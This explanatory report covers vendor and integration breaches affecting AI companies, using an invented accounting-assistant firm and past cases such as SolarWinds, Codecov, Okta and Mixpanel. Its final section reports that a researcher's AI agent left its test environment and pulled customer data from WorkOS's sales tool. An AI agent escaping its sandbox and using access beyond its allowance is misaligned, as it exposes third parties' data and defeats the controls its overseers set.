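# Vendor and integration breaches that reach AI companies and their customers

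## What AI companies and their customers hand to vendors

A company that sells an AI product usually runs only part of it. Outside companies, called vendors, supply services and software such as cloud computing, logins, visitor analytics, customer support chat and often the AI model itself. In doing so, they receive data, credentials or the ability to run code. Attackers who break into a vendor can therefore harm the AI company, the businesses that bought its product, or people who have never heard of either.

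This meaning of "vendor" is narrower than the everyday one. The *supplier* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers anyone who agrees to provide a product or service, which would include the firm that waters the office plants. That firm holds no customer records or passwords, so a breach there would expose little.

Breaches that involve an outside supplier are common. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the American telecoms company, examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from October 2024 to November 2025 and found a third party involved in 48 percent of them. The share was 30 percent in the previous edition and 15 percent in the one before, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). The category is broad, however. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) explains that it includes cases in which attackers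 used a flaw in a vendor's software to enter the victim's own machines without breaching the vendor. The figure also covers factories, hospitals and schools, not just software firms.

### One question, from click to answer

Fernhill, an invented company, sells an AI assistant to accountants. One of its customers is Dunmore, a small accounting firm in Leeds, where a bookkeeper named Ruth uses the assistant every day.

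When Ruth opens Fernhill's page in her browser, the page loads code from an analytics vendor, which Fernhill put there to learn which features people use. (Developers call ready-made vendor code like this an SDK, for software development kit.) The code reports to the vendor that Ruth's account opened the page, when, and from roughly where. According to *Default properties*, part of the documentation of the analytics vendor Mixpanel, the code sends the visitor's IP address to the vendor, which uses it to look up the city, region and country and then discards it. Fernhill also attaches Ruth's name and email to the record so that its staff can tell one user from another. This is ordinary practice. For example, Carta, a software firm, publishes what its vendors store, and one of them holds contact details, usage statistics and recordings of people using the product.

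Ruth then signs in through an outside login service, which checks her password and confirms to Fernhill that she is Ruth from Dunmore. The largest AI companies also buy login services from vendors. OpenAI (2026) names Okta's Auth0 as its authentication vendor in its published list of companies that process its customers' data.

Ruth uploads a letter that the tax office sent to one of Dunmore's clients, a plumber, and asks what he owes. Fernhill's server adds some instructions and sends the whole text to a gateway, a service that passes requests to many AI providers and holds the keys for them. Fernhill uses a gateway so that it can change models without rewriting its program. The gateway forwards the text to an inference provider, a company that runs AI models on its own machines for other companies, and the answer comes back the same way. Fernhill's server and the database where it saves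 the conversation run on a cloud host's computers. Model makers depend on such hosts too. OpenAI lists six companies for cloud infrastructure alone, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also spreads customer data over several.

The answer looks wrong to Ruth, so she clicks the chat bubble on the page. Another vendor's chat agent replies and files the exchange in Fernhill's customer relationship management (CRM) system, a database of a firm's customers, sales contacts and often support cases. OpenAI says its support vendors receive only the customer data that the customer chooses to share in a support case. That limits what the vendors receive, but a customer with a wrong answer has good reason to share the data, and Ruth pastes in the plumber's letter.

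Ruth can't see two more connections. Dunmore's manager has linked the assistant to the firm's shared drive through an integration, a standing technical connection that lets one company's service read or change data in another's. For this, Fernhill keeps an OAuth token, a credential that lets one app act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. Fernhill's developers also built its own program mostly from software packages, ready-made code that companies and volunteers publish for anyone to use. According to *Manage dependencies for third-party libraries*, a guide from the software-monitoring company Dynatrace, most of the code running in an app is typically third-party.

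Fernhill's arrangements are modest compared with those of real companies. Superset, a software company that uses Anthropic's models, has 11 entries on its *Subprocessors* (2026) page, including separate firms for the database, email, error reports and payments. OpenAI's list has 19 outside companies. Anthropic's had 20 on July 21, 2026, in a copy captured by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms.

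Those lists use the term "subprocessor", which comes from data protection law. Under British law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. ICO's *Controllers and processors* (2022), guidance from the UK's data regulator, gives the example of a gym (the controller) that hands its members' addresses to a printer (the processor) for invitations. For the plumber's letter, Dunmore is the controller and Fernhill is the processor. The inference provider is a subprocessor, a vendor that handles personal data for a processor. Fernhill needs Dunmore's written authorization to use one, under Article 28 of the UK's data protection regulation.

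The same company can have different roles for different data. The analytics vendor holds Ruth's email address because Fernhill wants to study its own product, which probably makes Fernhill the controller of that record and the vendor an ordinary processor. So a list of subprocessors may omit a vendor that holds every user's name and email. It also need not include the publishers of software packages, who receive no personal data, although their code runs inside the systems that handle that data.

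### Copies, credentials and code

AI companies and their customers can give a vendor copies of data, credentials, or the right to run code, and many vendors receive more than one of these.

| Vendor | Copies of data | Credentials | Where its code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page analytics | Ruth's name, email, city, pages opened | None | Ruth's browser |
| Login service | Name, email, sign-in history | Can vouch for any user | The login page |
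| Gateway | Prompts and answers, as long as it keeps logs | Fernhill's keys for several AI providers | The gateway's own servers |
| Inference provider | Prompts and answers, as long as it keeps logs | None | The provider's own servers |
| Cloud host | All saved conversations | Every key and password in Fernhill's program | Underneath Fernhill's program |
| Chat agent and CRM | Contact details, support conversations, pasted files | Tokens for any system connected to it | Ruth's browser |
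| Software packages | None | None to begin with | Inside Fernhill's program |

Verizon sorts third-party breaches in nearly the same way. According to TechTarget, its categories are a vendor whose software the victim runs, a vendor that stores the victim's data, and a vendor with a connection into the victim's systems.

An attacker who copies the data can read and keep it. The analytics records would show that Ruth works at Dunmore and uses Fernhill, which is enough to write her a convincing fake email about a Fernhill invoice. The gateway's logs would contain the plumber's letter itself. Nobody can undo that exposure, and the plumber cannot change their tax history. But the thief gets only what the vendor held on the day of the theft, which depends on what Fernhill sent and how long the vendor kept it. OpenAI's list shows limits on both. Some of its vendors receive no data from customers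 of its programming service who have a zero data retention arrangement, and its moderation platform keeps samples of flagged content only while a review lasts.

Credentials let an attacker act as well as read. Fernhill's gateway holds API keys. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, and an API key is a secret string that lets a program use a service at the key owner's expense. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares the key to a credit card number, since whoever holds it can run up charges. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* also lists lost data, a used-up quota and interrupted service as risks. A thief with Fernhill's keys could run AI models at Fernhill's expense until Ruth's assistant stops answering. Whether the thief could also read anything depends on the key's scope, which is the list of actions and data it permits.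 The OAuth token for Dunmore's shared drive is a more serious loss, because it gives access to a customer's files.

Anthropic warns that anyone who uploads a key to an outside tool gives that tool's developer access to their account. Fernhill accepted this when it signed up for the gateway. It can cancel a stolen key and issue another within minutes, a remedy it lacks for copied data, but only if it knows about the theft. Anthropic and OpenAI both advise customers to replace keys on a schedule (Anthropic gives every 90 days as an example), and OpenAI lets administrators cap a key's lifetime, so that a stolen key eventually stops working even if nobody notices the theft.

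The right to run code is the hardest of the three to limit, because what the attacker gains depends on where the code runs. In Ruth's browser, the analytics vendor's script shares the page with everything she types. Dynatrace warns that a malicious library there can take full control of the user's session. Pentaho's *Third party Javascript Management Cheat Sheet* quotes the risks listed by OWASP, a nonprofit that writes guidance on web security. They include leaking sensitive information to the third party, running outside code on the user's machine, and losing control over changes. If the browser fetches the script from the vendor each time, Fernhill may inspect it on Monday and its customers may receive a different version on Tuesday, even though Fernhill hasn't changed its own page.

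Code running on Fernhill's server can usually read the company's credentials. Developers try not to write keys into their source code, since anyone who gets a copy of the code then has the keys. Instead, as OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend, they put keys in environment variables, which are settings supplied to a running program. The program can then fetch its key with a single line of code, but any package inside the program can ordinarily do the same, including a malicious one. Some other precautions also fail against a malicious package. For example, OpenAI lets customers restrict access to approved network addresses. This would stop a thief who tried Fernhill's key from elsewhere, but not a package on Fernhill's server, which is already at an approved address.

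The table's "none" for software packages is true only until one of them turns malicious. A malicious package could use the keys to reach saved conversations and the OAuth tokens to reach customers' drives.

### Whose breach it was

If a thief breaks into the analytics vendor and copies its records, Fernhill can truthfully announce that nobody breached its own systems. But Ruth, who gave her details to Fernhill, gets the same fake invoice she would get if the thief had taken the same names and addresses from Fernhill's database. Changing her password doesn't protect her from it in either case.

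After a break-in at its own database, Fernhill can read the logs, close the hole and work out who was affected, but after a break-in at the vendor it has to wait for the vendor to do these things. Vendors can be slow to fix even known weaknesses. Among outside suppliers whose cloud accounts had missing or badly secured multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password), Verizon found that only 23 percent had fixed the problem completely. For weak passwords and wrongly set permissions, it took almost eight months to resolve half of the cases.

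News of the breach also passes through more parties. Under Article 33 of the same UK regulation, a processor must tell the controller "without undue delay", and the controller must tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible. If the inference provider loses the plumber's letter, it tells Fernhill, and Dunmore's 72 hours start only when Fernhill tells Dunmore. The plumber, who has no account with Fernhill or the provider, is the last to be told about the breach.

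Stolen credentials make the two kinds of breach harder to tell apart. If a thief takes a token from one of Fernhill's vendors and uses it to open Fernhill's CRM, the break-in happened at the vendor, but the data left from Fernhill's own account. Fernhill's logs may show only a familiar connection acting within its permissions. The customer is sometimes partly at fault. Fernhill, for example, could have given the vendor a token with fewer permissions. Verizon's analysts, as quoted by TechTarget, trace many such breaches to weak authentication, credentials that nobody had replaced, and accounts with more permissions than they needed, though they concede that these breaches look unpreventable from the victim's side.

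### Harm in both directions

In the cases so far, Fernhill has mostly been the buyer, and a vendor's breach has reached the AI company. To Dunmore, though, Fernhill is a vendor. It holds Dunmore's questions, its clients' letters, and a token for its shared drive, and it holds the same for every other accounting firm it serves. An attacker who broke into Fernhill could reach all of this without breaking into each firm. These firms are Fernhill's downstream customers, a term that covers any company or person harmed by a breach at a supplier, directly or through a chain of suppliers. The plumber is also a downstream customer, two steps further from the inference provider than Fernhill is.

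What a breach exposes depends on where it starts. A breach at an analytics or support vendor tends to expose what an AI company knows about its users, such as who they are and what they complained about. A breach at the AI company can expose the material users gave the assistant to work on. That can include many of a firm's files and emails, since an assistant is more useful the more of them it can open.

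Real companies are often customers and vendors at once. OpenAI and Anthropic each use Intercom, a customer-chat company, for user support. Intercom's *Subprocessors* page lists OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models power the AI features Intercom sells. If Fernhill's chat bubble works the same way, the plumber's letter goes to a model maker twice, once when Ruth asks her question and again when she complains about the answer.

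## Supply-chain compromises before generative AI

Attackers were breaking into companies through their vendors, known as supply-chain compromise, long before AI assistants were sold. Five cases between 2013 and 2022 cover the main routes: a contractor's login, a software update, a tool that runs while developers build software, an outsourced support desk, and connections between apps.

News reports about such cases often confuse the number of customers exposed with the number exploited. A customer is exposed if it received the tampered software or had an account the attacker could have opened, and exploited if the attacker went on to do something, such as copy files. Vendors tend to publish the number exposed early, because they can work it out from download records or access logs, but counting the exploited customers can take months.

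### Target: a contractor's login

The American retail chain Target gave a login to a refrigeration contractor, Fazio Mechanical Services. Fazio (2014) said it used the connection only for billing, contracts and project management, and never controlled the stores' heating or cooling.

The US Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft from press and expert reports. At least two months before the theft, attackers emailed malware to Fazio, a Target contractor, and stole its password. They entered Target's network on November 12, 2013, and by November 30 they had infected most of the tills with a program that copied card details as customers paid. The staff could not establish how the attackers got from a billing system to the tills, but a former member of Target's security team thought the company had probably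 not fully separated the two. Krebs on Security's *Inside Target Corp., Days After 2013 Breach* (2015) reports a similar finding by Verizon consultants, whom Target hired days after the breach: nothing inside the network would stop an intruder from reaching every till in every store.

Target's security software raised alarms from about November 28, but staff did not act on them. The attackers began taking data out on December 2. Target learned of the breach on December 12, when the Justice Department called. By then the thieves had 40 million card numbers and the contact details of up to 70 million people. The attackers used Fazio's login to reach one company, Target, and the people harmed were mostly its shoppers.

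### SolarWinds: a software update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Customers trusted Orion updates and installed them on machines with broad visibility into the rest of their networks.

Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. That October, the intruders practiced inserting code into the company's Orion software. According to SolarWinds' timeline, they began inserting a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an outsider control the machine, on February 20, 2020. They tampered with the automated system that turns source code into a finished product and left the stored source code unchanged, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. A programmer reading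 the source code would therefore have found nothing wrong. Orion releases from March to June 2020 carried the backdoor. It went unnoticed until November, when the security company FireEye detected an intruder in its own systems, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021).

SolarWinds had more than 300,000 customers. About 33,000 used Orion, and fewer than 18,000 may have installed an infected version, according to a company filing that Krebs on Security (2020) reported. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), the security adviser Anne Neuberger counted 9 federal agencies and about 100 companies that the attackers had exploited. SolarWinds later put the total below 100 customers. Both counts are less than 1 percent of the 18,000 that many journalists had treated as the number of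 victims.

The company gives several reasons for the gap. Some customers downloaded the update but never installed it. Others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. SolarWinds believes the attackers made contact with only a few of the rest. It based this estimate on a sample of internet lookup records and had an interest in a low number, but the government's figure is close to its own. The attack was still serious. Neuberger said the attackers had probably compromised any file or email on the affected networks, and many of the victims were technology companies whose own products could be used for further attacks. The thousands of other customers still had to find out whether they had been compromised.

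### Codecov: a tool in the build system

Codecov sells a tool that shows developers how much of their code their tests check. Customers ran its Bash Uploader script in their build systems, which automatically assemble and test new code. These systems often hold passwords and keys in environment variables. Many build systems fetched the latest version of the script from Codecov for every run.

Codecov accidentally left a credential in a publicly downloadable copy of its software. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), an attacker extracted the credential and used it to add one line to the company's Bash Uploader script. The line sent each customer's environment variables and the address of its code to an outside server. The altered script was live during 108 periods between January 31 and April 1, 2021, according to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security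 Update* (2021).

A customer discovered the change to Codecov's script by comparing the script's checksum, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, with the one Codecov had published. Any customer could have done this from the start, but Codecov admits that it had not properly documented how. It notified its users on April 15, two weeks after learning of the change.

In its accounts of the breach, Codecov does not say how many customers ran the altered script. Reuters' *Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites* (2021) cites unnamed investigators who said the hackers had gained access to hundreds of customers' networks.

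Some customers published their own findings. HashiCorp (2021), which makes cloud software, reported that the private key it used to sign its products' checksums had been exposed. A thief with that key could have made a fake HashiCorp download look genuine, extending the attack to HashiCorp's customers. HashiCorp replaced the key and found no evidence that anyone had misused it. The software company WSO2 also ran the affected tool and found no sign of compromise. Its *Codecov supply chain breach* notes that the company had not connected its sensitive private code to the tool.

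### Okta and Sitel: a support contractor

Okta sells login services to other companies. In 2022 some of its support staff worked for a contractor, Sitel, and used an internal Okta tool called SuperUser to help customers with their accounts. Okta had limited the tool so that support engineers could trigger a password reset but could not choose the new password, create users or download customer databases.

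Attackers had access to Sitel's systems from January 16 to 21, 2022. On January 20, Okta saw someone try to add a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account and suspended the account 70 minutes later. Okta alerted Sitel, which hired investigators, and waited for their report. On March 22, a hacking group called LAPSUS$ posted screenshots of Okta's internal tools online. Okta received Sitel's full report about nine hours later. Okta conceded in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) that it should have "more actively and forcefully compelled information from Sitel".

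Okta first announced that the breach might have affected 366 customers, about 2.5 percent of the total. It had counted every customer whose account any Sitel employee had opened in those five days, even for ordinary support work. A month later, Okta (2022) reported that the attackers had controlled one engineer's computer for 25 minutes and opened two customers' accounts. They had failed to change any settings or reset any passwords. Okta commissioned the investigation behind these findings, but it also gave the 366 customers their logs so they could check for themselves.

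Okta dropped Sitel and decided to manage the computers of outside support staff itself. That would let it investigate any future incident without waiting for a contractor's report.

### Heroku and Travis CI: tokens for other people's code

GitHub is a website where developers store code in project folders called repositories. Many of its users had connected their GitHub accounts to Heroku, which hosts apps, or to Travis CI, which builds and tests code. To do their work, both services held OAuth tokens for those accounts.

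Heroku's *April 2022 Incident Review* (2022) traces the theft of customers' GitHub tokens to an attacker who found a token for one of Heroku's automated accounts in an archived repository. On April 7, 2022, the attacker used that account token to enter a database and download the GitHub tokens. Heroku thinks the attacker reached the repository through another company's integration, but could not confirm which one.

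GitHub's *Security alert* (2022) reports that, for most people who had connected the affected apps, the attacker only listed the organizations they belonged to. The attacker then picked targets from these lists and downloaded private repositories from dozens of organizations.

One of them was npm, a GitHub-owned service that distributes software packages. Its private code contained keys to its Amazon cloud account, and the attacker used one to copy files. GitHub noticed on April 12. It said at first that the attacker had not obtained any user account data. Six weeks later, GitHub's *npm security update* (2022) reported that the attacker had stolen an old backup with the usernames, email addresses and scrambled passwords of about 100,000 people. The attacker had also taken private packages belonging to two organizations. GitHub checked every version of every package and concluded that the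 attacker had changed none. A malicious change to a popular package could have spread to its users much as the Orion update did.

On May 16, Heroku discovered that on April 7 the attacker had copied a second database, which held settings from customers' build systems. It told those customers on May 18, almost six weeks after the theft.

Travis CI disputes its part in the case. Its *SECURITY BULLETIN* (2022) says the attacker took a key that linked Heroku to Travis CI but did not give access to customers' code. In its April 27 update, however, GitHub still listed Travis CI's tokens among those the attacker had used. GitHub was probably better placed to know, because the attacker's requests came to its servers.

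### How the counts compare

| Case | Exposed | Exploited | Time to discovery | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 company | 1 company | 30 days | US Justice Department |
| SolarWinds | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 | About 8 months | FireEye, a victim |
| Codecov | No total | Hundreds, according to Reuters' sources | 60 days | A customer |
| Okta and Sitel | Up to 366 customers | 2 | 4 days, but 2 months for the extent | Okta, then the attackers' own screenshots |
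| Heroku and Travis CI | Everyone who had connected the apps; no total | Dozens of organizations | 5 days | GitHub |

The times run from the attacker's first known use of each route, which for SolarWinds means the first infected release.

The gap between the exposed and exploited counts comes partly from the attackers' choices. Spying on a network takes skilled work, so the SolarWinds intruders concentrated on valuable targets, and the thief of the GitHub tokens looked through lists before downloading anything. The exposed count still matters to defenders because every exposed customer has to check its logs and replace its credentials. The exploited count is also less certain than it looks. HashiCorp's finding of no evidence of exploitation is reassuring, but a customer with poor logs could truthfully report the same.

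### What carries over to AI services

Much of this applies to a company like the invented Fernhill. Its customers are exposed to vendors that Fernhill chose, as Target's shoppers were to Fazio. Its build system probably holds both its AI provider keys and its database password, and a compromised script like Codecov's would send both to a thief. The 2026 incident at LiteLLM, a gateway, also began with software that customers trusted, and the 2025 Salesloft Drift thefts used stolen OAuth tokens, as the Heroku attacker had. Fernhill should also expect to learn of a breach late, perhaps from someone other than the vendor responsible.

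Secrets are harder to find in the data that AI services store. Codecov could tell its customers to run one command that listed every environment variable and to replace anything secret, but no command lists the secrets in a year of conversations. Ruth, the bookkeeper at Dunmore, may have pasted a client's tax login into the middle of a question. An agent trace, the stored record of an AI agent's session, can contain a password because the agent opened a settings file while fixing a bug. GitHub had a small version of this problem in 2022 when, separately from the attack, it found access tokens and some readable passwords in npm's internal logs. It searched all of npm's logs and deleted the affected ones. An AI company can't do this as easily, since its customers often want to keep their conversations. Software can recognize many kinds of access token by their format, but it can't easily tell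 a password in an ordinary sentence from any other word.

Stolen access to AI models is also easy to sell. Target's thieves sold card numbers too, and one seller offered refunds for cards that banks had already cancelled. But the SolarWinds intruders had to work on each network separately, which must have limited how many they could exploit. A thief with thousands of AI keys could use or resell nearly all of them, a practice called LLMjacking. A much larger share of exposed customers may therefore be exploited when AI keys are stolen than in the SolarWinds breach, unless the owners have set low spending limits or cancel the keys quickly.

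Finally, employees can connect AI tools to company data themselves. Target and Okta had chosen their contractors, but in the GitHub case individual developers could authorize apps, which is closer to what happens with AI tools. GitHub advised its customers to review those connections and remove any they no longer needed. The person who authorizes an AI assistant may be a bookkeeper with access to every client's file. If Ruth connects a second assistant to Dunmore's shared drive without telling her manager, the firm won't know it has a token to cancel, and the vendor's warning may go only to Ruth.

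## Account details held by analytics and login vendors: Mixpanel and WorkOS

The analytics vendor whose code runs on Fernhill's page holds none of Fernhill's keys or tokens, so someone who breaks into the vendor's systems mainly gets a list of users. In November 2025, an attacker took such a list, which included some of OpenAI's customers, from the analytics vendor Mixpanel. A year later, an intruder copied similar details from WorkOS, which sells login services, along with extracts from conversations between WorkOS staff and customers.

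### Why an analytics vendor knows users' names

Mixpanel stores each action in an app, such as a click, as an event and each user as a profile. An identifier links each event to the profile of the user who performed it.

That identifier can be a meaningless number. Fernhill could count how many people use a feature just as well if Mixpanel's records listed Ruth only as user 48213. Mixpanel has her name and email address only if Fernhill sends them, and Mixpanel's documentation gives some reasons to do so. Its *Reserved Properties* lists standard fields for names, email addresses and phone numbers. Names appear in the reports Fernhill's staff read, and Fernhill must fill in the email field to email a group of users through a connected marketing service. A product manager who might later want to email everyone who tried a new feature therefore has a reason to send every user's address in advance.

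Organization IDs have a similar purpose. Mixpanel can keep a profile for a group as well as for a person. Fernhill sells to firms, so it labels Ruth's activity with Dunmore's ID to see whether Dunmore as a whole still uses the assistant or is likely to cancel.

By default, Mixpanel uses each visitor's IP address to look up their city, region and country. Customers can turn this off only for all three at once, so a company that wants only its users' countries gets their cities too.

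### From a text message to OpenAI's users

On November 8, 2025, Mixpanel detected a smishing campaign, which uses fake text messages to trick people into giving away passwords or other access. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* (2025) does not explain who received the texts or how they led to customers' data. In response, Mixpanel ended all active sessions, replaced compromised credentials, reset every employee's password and examined its login and export logs. Judging by these steps, the attacker probably signed in with stolen credentials and used an ordinary export function, but Mixpanel has not confirmed this.

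According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel became aware on November 9 that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, on a date OpenAI does not give, and shared the affected dataset on November 25. OpenAI published its notice on November 26 and began contacting affected users and organizations. Mixpanel published its own statement on November 27.

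OpenAI received the data 16 days after Mixpanel learned of the theft. Until then, OpenAI probably could not tell which users to warn, and the thief could already have been writing to them.

OpenAI originally said in its notice that the breach affected users of its API, who are mostly developers and companies building on its models. On December 19, it corrected the notice to include a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help center tickets or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI says it had notified these people along with everyone else in November. But for three weeks, anyone who read only the public notice had reason to think that the breach had not affected ChatGPT users.

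The table lists the fields OpenAI says the attacker may have taken. The other two columns are inferences from Mixpanel's documentation and from how phishing works.

| Field | How Mixpanel probably got it | Use in a fake message |
|---|---|---|
| Name | OpenAI sent it | A personal greeting |
| Email address | OpenAI sent it | The address where real OpenAI messages arrive |
| Organization or user ID | OpenAI sent it | A detail that few outsiders know |
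| City, state and country | From the internet address | A believable sign-in alert |
| Operating system and browser | Automatically | A believable sign-in alert |
| Referring website | Automatically | A hint about how the person uses the service |

According to OpenAI, the attacker did not get chats, prompts, answers, API usage data, passwords, API keys, login tokens, payment details or government IDs. OpenAI could check this against its copy of the dataset, but it relied on Mixpanel to identify everything the attacker had exported.

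### What a phisher could do with the list

Suppose Owen, a developer, manages Fernhill's account with OpenAI. None of the stolen fields would let a thief log in as Owen, so the thief would have to persuade him to hand something over. Just knowing who is on the list helps with this, since most of them probably use the API and many can create keys that bill a company.

Owen routinely deletes fake emails about accounts he doesn't have. A fake email based on the Mixpanel data would reach the address he registered with OpenAI and greet him by name. It could also quote Fernhill's organization ID. If Owen checked the ID against his account page, it would match, and he might wrongly conclude that only OpenAI could have written the message. A fake security alert could correctly name his usual city and browser. OpenAI was also emailing affected customers about the breach, so a fake message about Mixpanel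 would not have seemed strange.

OpenAI warned customers about such messages and told them to check that the sender used an official OpenAI domain. It also said it never asks for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat. Knowing that probably protects Owen best, because it works even if every personal detail in the message is correct. OpenAI also recommended multifactor authentication, which can protect his account if he types his password into a fake page. Multifactor authentication would not help if he pasted in an API key, because a program can use a key without a second login step. OpenAI did not advise customers to replace their keys or passwords, which was reasonable because the thief had taken neither.

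### Other customers, and a disputed theft

Mixpanel said that the incident affected a "limited number" of its customers and that it had contacted all of them, but it did not publish the number or list the types of data involved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, mocked this in *The Breachies 2025* with a "Say Something Without Saying Anything" award. It also argued that apps that send personal information to outside companies, even ones unrelated to advertising, give attackers more places to find it.

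Several of the customers that came forward help people calculate tax on cryptocurrency. CoinTracker warned its users about exposed email addresses, approximate locations and device details, according to Protos' *OpenAI, CoinTracker user data leaked after third-party hacked via SMS*. Koinly warned of a possible leak of email addresses and said it stored wallet and tax data separately, according to Value The Markets' *Koinly Faces Potential Email Address Leak After Third-Party Breach*. CoinLedger also published a notice, which Rescana's *Mixpanel Vendor Incident* cites. A list of email addresses from such companies is more useful to a thief than a random list because most of the people on it own cryptocurrency.

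In December 2025, Pornhub told users of its paid service that hackers had taken some of their analytics records through Mixpanel, according to The Record's *Millions impacted by PornHub, SoundCloud data breaches* (2025). Mixpanel disputed this, telling Cyber Daily that it could find no indication that anyone had stolen the data from it, in November or at any other time. It said a legitimate employee account at Pornhub's parent company had last opened the data in 2023. By December 16, Pornhub had removed Mixpanel's name from its advisory, according to Hackread's *Hackers Claim Stealing 94GB of Pornhub Premium User Watch Histories* (2025).

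The public evidence does not establish how the hackers got the records. Hackread reports that Pornhub said it stopped using Mixpanel in 2021. If Mixpanel is right about 2023, the records were still available about two years after Pornhub left. The hackers claimed to have viewing histories, which shows how sensitive a log of ordinary clicks can be when it includes a name or an email address.

Some reports discussed a breach at the music service SoundCloud alongside Mixpanel's. SoundCloud blamed unauthorized activity in "an ancillary service dashboard" and said the breach affected about 20 percent of its users, which The Record estimated at roughly 40 million people. SoundCloud did not name Mixpanel, so those users should not be counted among Mixpanel's victims.

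### Whether OpenAI was breached

OpenAI said in its notice, "This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems." That appears to be an accurate description of the break-in, since the attacker entered Mixpanel's systems and OpenAI found no evidence of any effect outside them. The distinction matters because an attacker inside OpenAI's own systems might have reached customers' keys and conversations.

OpenAI chose to put Mixpanel on its developer site and to send it data that identified people. OpenAI says it used Mixpanel to understand how people used the product and to improve its services, but that doesn't explain why Mixpanel needed names and email addresses. OpenAI could have sent only a random ID for each user and kept the list matching IDs to people on its own servers. The thief would then have had users' cities and browsers but no way to contact them.

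This would have had some drawbacks. Staff investigating a particular customer's problem would have had to look up the ID first, and OpenAI could not have used Mixpanel's data to email groups of users. It has not said whether it used the data for either purpose. If it only wanted to know which pages people used, it had little reason to send names.

OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its other vendors and raised its requirements for them. In its notice, OpenAI did not mention sending vendors less data. A more secure replacement would be harder to break into, but if OpenAI sent it the same fields, a thief who succeeded would get the same kinds of account details. OpenAI also did not say in the notice whether Mixpanel had deleted the records it still held, which matters more given the Pornhub dispute.

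Courts have not decided how much responsibility OpenAI or Mixpanel bears. On December 1, 2025, a California resident, Jon Woodard, filed a proposed class action against both companies, alleging that they had failed to protect users' data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025). Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, describes both defenses. OpenAI argued that its terms of use required users to arbitrate individually. Mixpanel argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, and that their claims against it failed because they were OpenAI's customers, not its own. If both arguments had succeeded, users could not have sued OpenAI as a group and would have had no case against Mixpanel, which lost their data.

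The plaintiffs dropped the suit before answering either argument. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026) reported that the dismissal was without prejudice, so they can file it again.

Another plaintiff, Zebraline Group, reported a social engineering attempt (manipulating someone into giving up access or information) and linked it to the breach. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed its suit but allowed it to refile its negligence claim. These details come from Rankiteo's *OpenAI and Mixpanel*, a brief summary of a Bloomberg Law article that gives the wrong date for the breach, so they warrant some caution. The summary does not indicate whether the attempt succeeded.

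### WorkOS: a login company's sales records

WorkOS sells software that developers use to let business customers sign in with their work accounts. Its first bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), describes unauthorized access to an internal tool that its sales team used to look up customers. WorkOS found no evidence that the breach let an attacker sign in as other companies' users, which would be the worst kind of breach at such a vendor.

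The tool combined records from WorkOS's CRM, support and messaging systems, so one break-in exposed material from all of them. The intruder got names, email addresses, phone numbers, job titles and customers' account histories, as well as summaries and excerpts of sales calls, support discussions and Slack conversations. Some records showed how customers used WorkOS's products and whether their connections to its service were working. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) added that a limited number of support messages contained email addresses of customers' own users, who may never have heard of WorkOS.

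These records would help a phisher more than the Mixpanel data would. A caller who knew that a company's sign-in connection had recently failed, and which employee had asked for help, could easily pass for WorkOS support. The job titles would help the caller find someone who controls sign-ins for the whole company. WorkOS advised customers to verify unexpected requests, even those that mentioned a real colleague or support conversation.

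WorkOS's customers also had less chance to prevent the exposure than OpenAI had with Mixpanel, because it is hard to get help with a broken login without giving a name and describing the problem. WorkOS decided how long to keep those support conversations and how many of them one sales tool could open.

WorkOS names four gaps in the tool's protection:

- Anyone on the internet could send requests to the tool, although only staff needed it.
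- The tool accepted a predictable credential that developers had intended for use on their own machines.
- It did not limit how quickly someone could make requests, which allowed bulk copying.
- Monitoring missed the first known access on October 25. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system on October 30, after the bulk copying had ended.

Closing either of the first two gaps would probably have kept the intruder out. Of the other two fixes, a limit on requests would have slowed the copying, and an alert on October 25 would have given WorkOS five days to stop it. WorkOS had moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with stronger protections, but had not yet moved this one.

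After the first bulletin, a security researcher contacted WorkOS, which concluded that the researcher's AI agent had left its test environment and accessed the tool unintentionally. An outside forensics firm helped match the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs, so the attribution looks solid. The researcher told WorkOS they had deleted the data and not shared it with anyone. WorkOS could not prove this from its logs, so its customers still have reason to watch for phishing.

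WorkOS cut the tool off from the internet on October 30 and, by the next day, had revoked or replaced the credentials for the systems connected to it. It also blocked internet access to all its other internally developed tools. Since November 3, it has regularly tested its internet-facing systems with ARTEX, the AI hacking framework the researcher used, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026).

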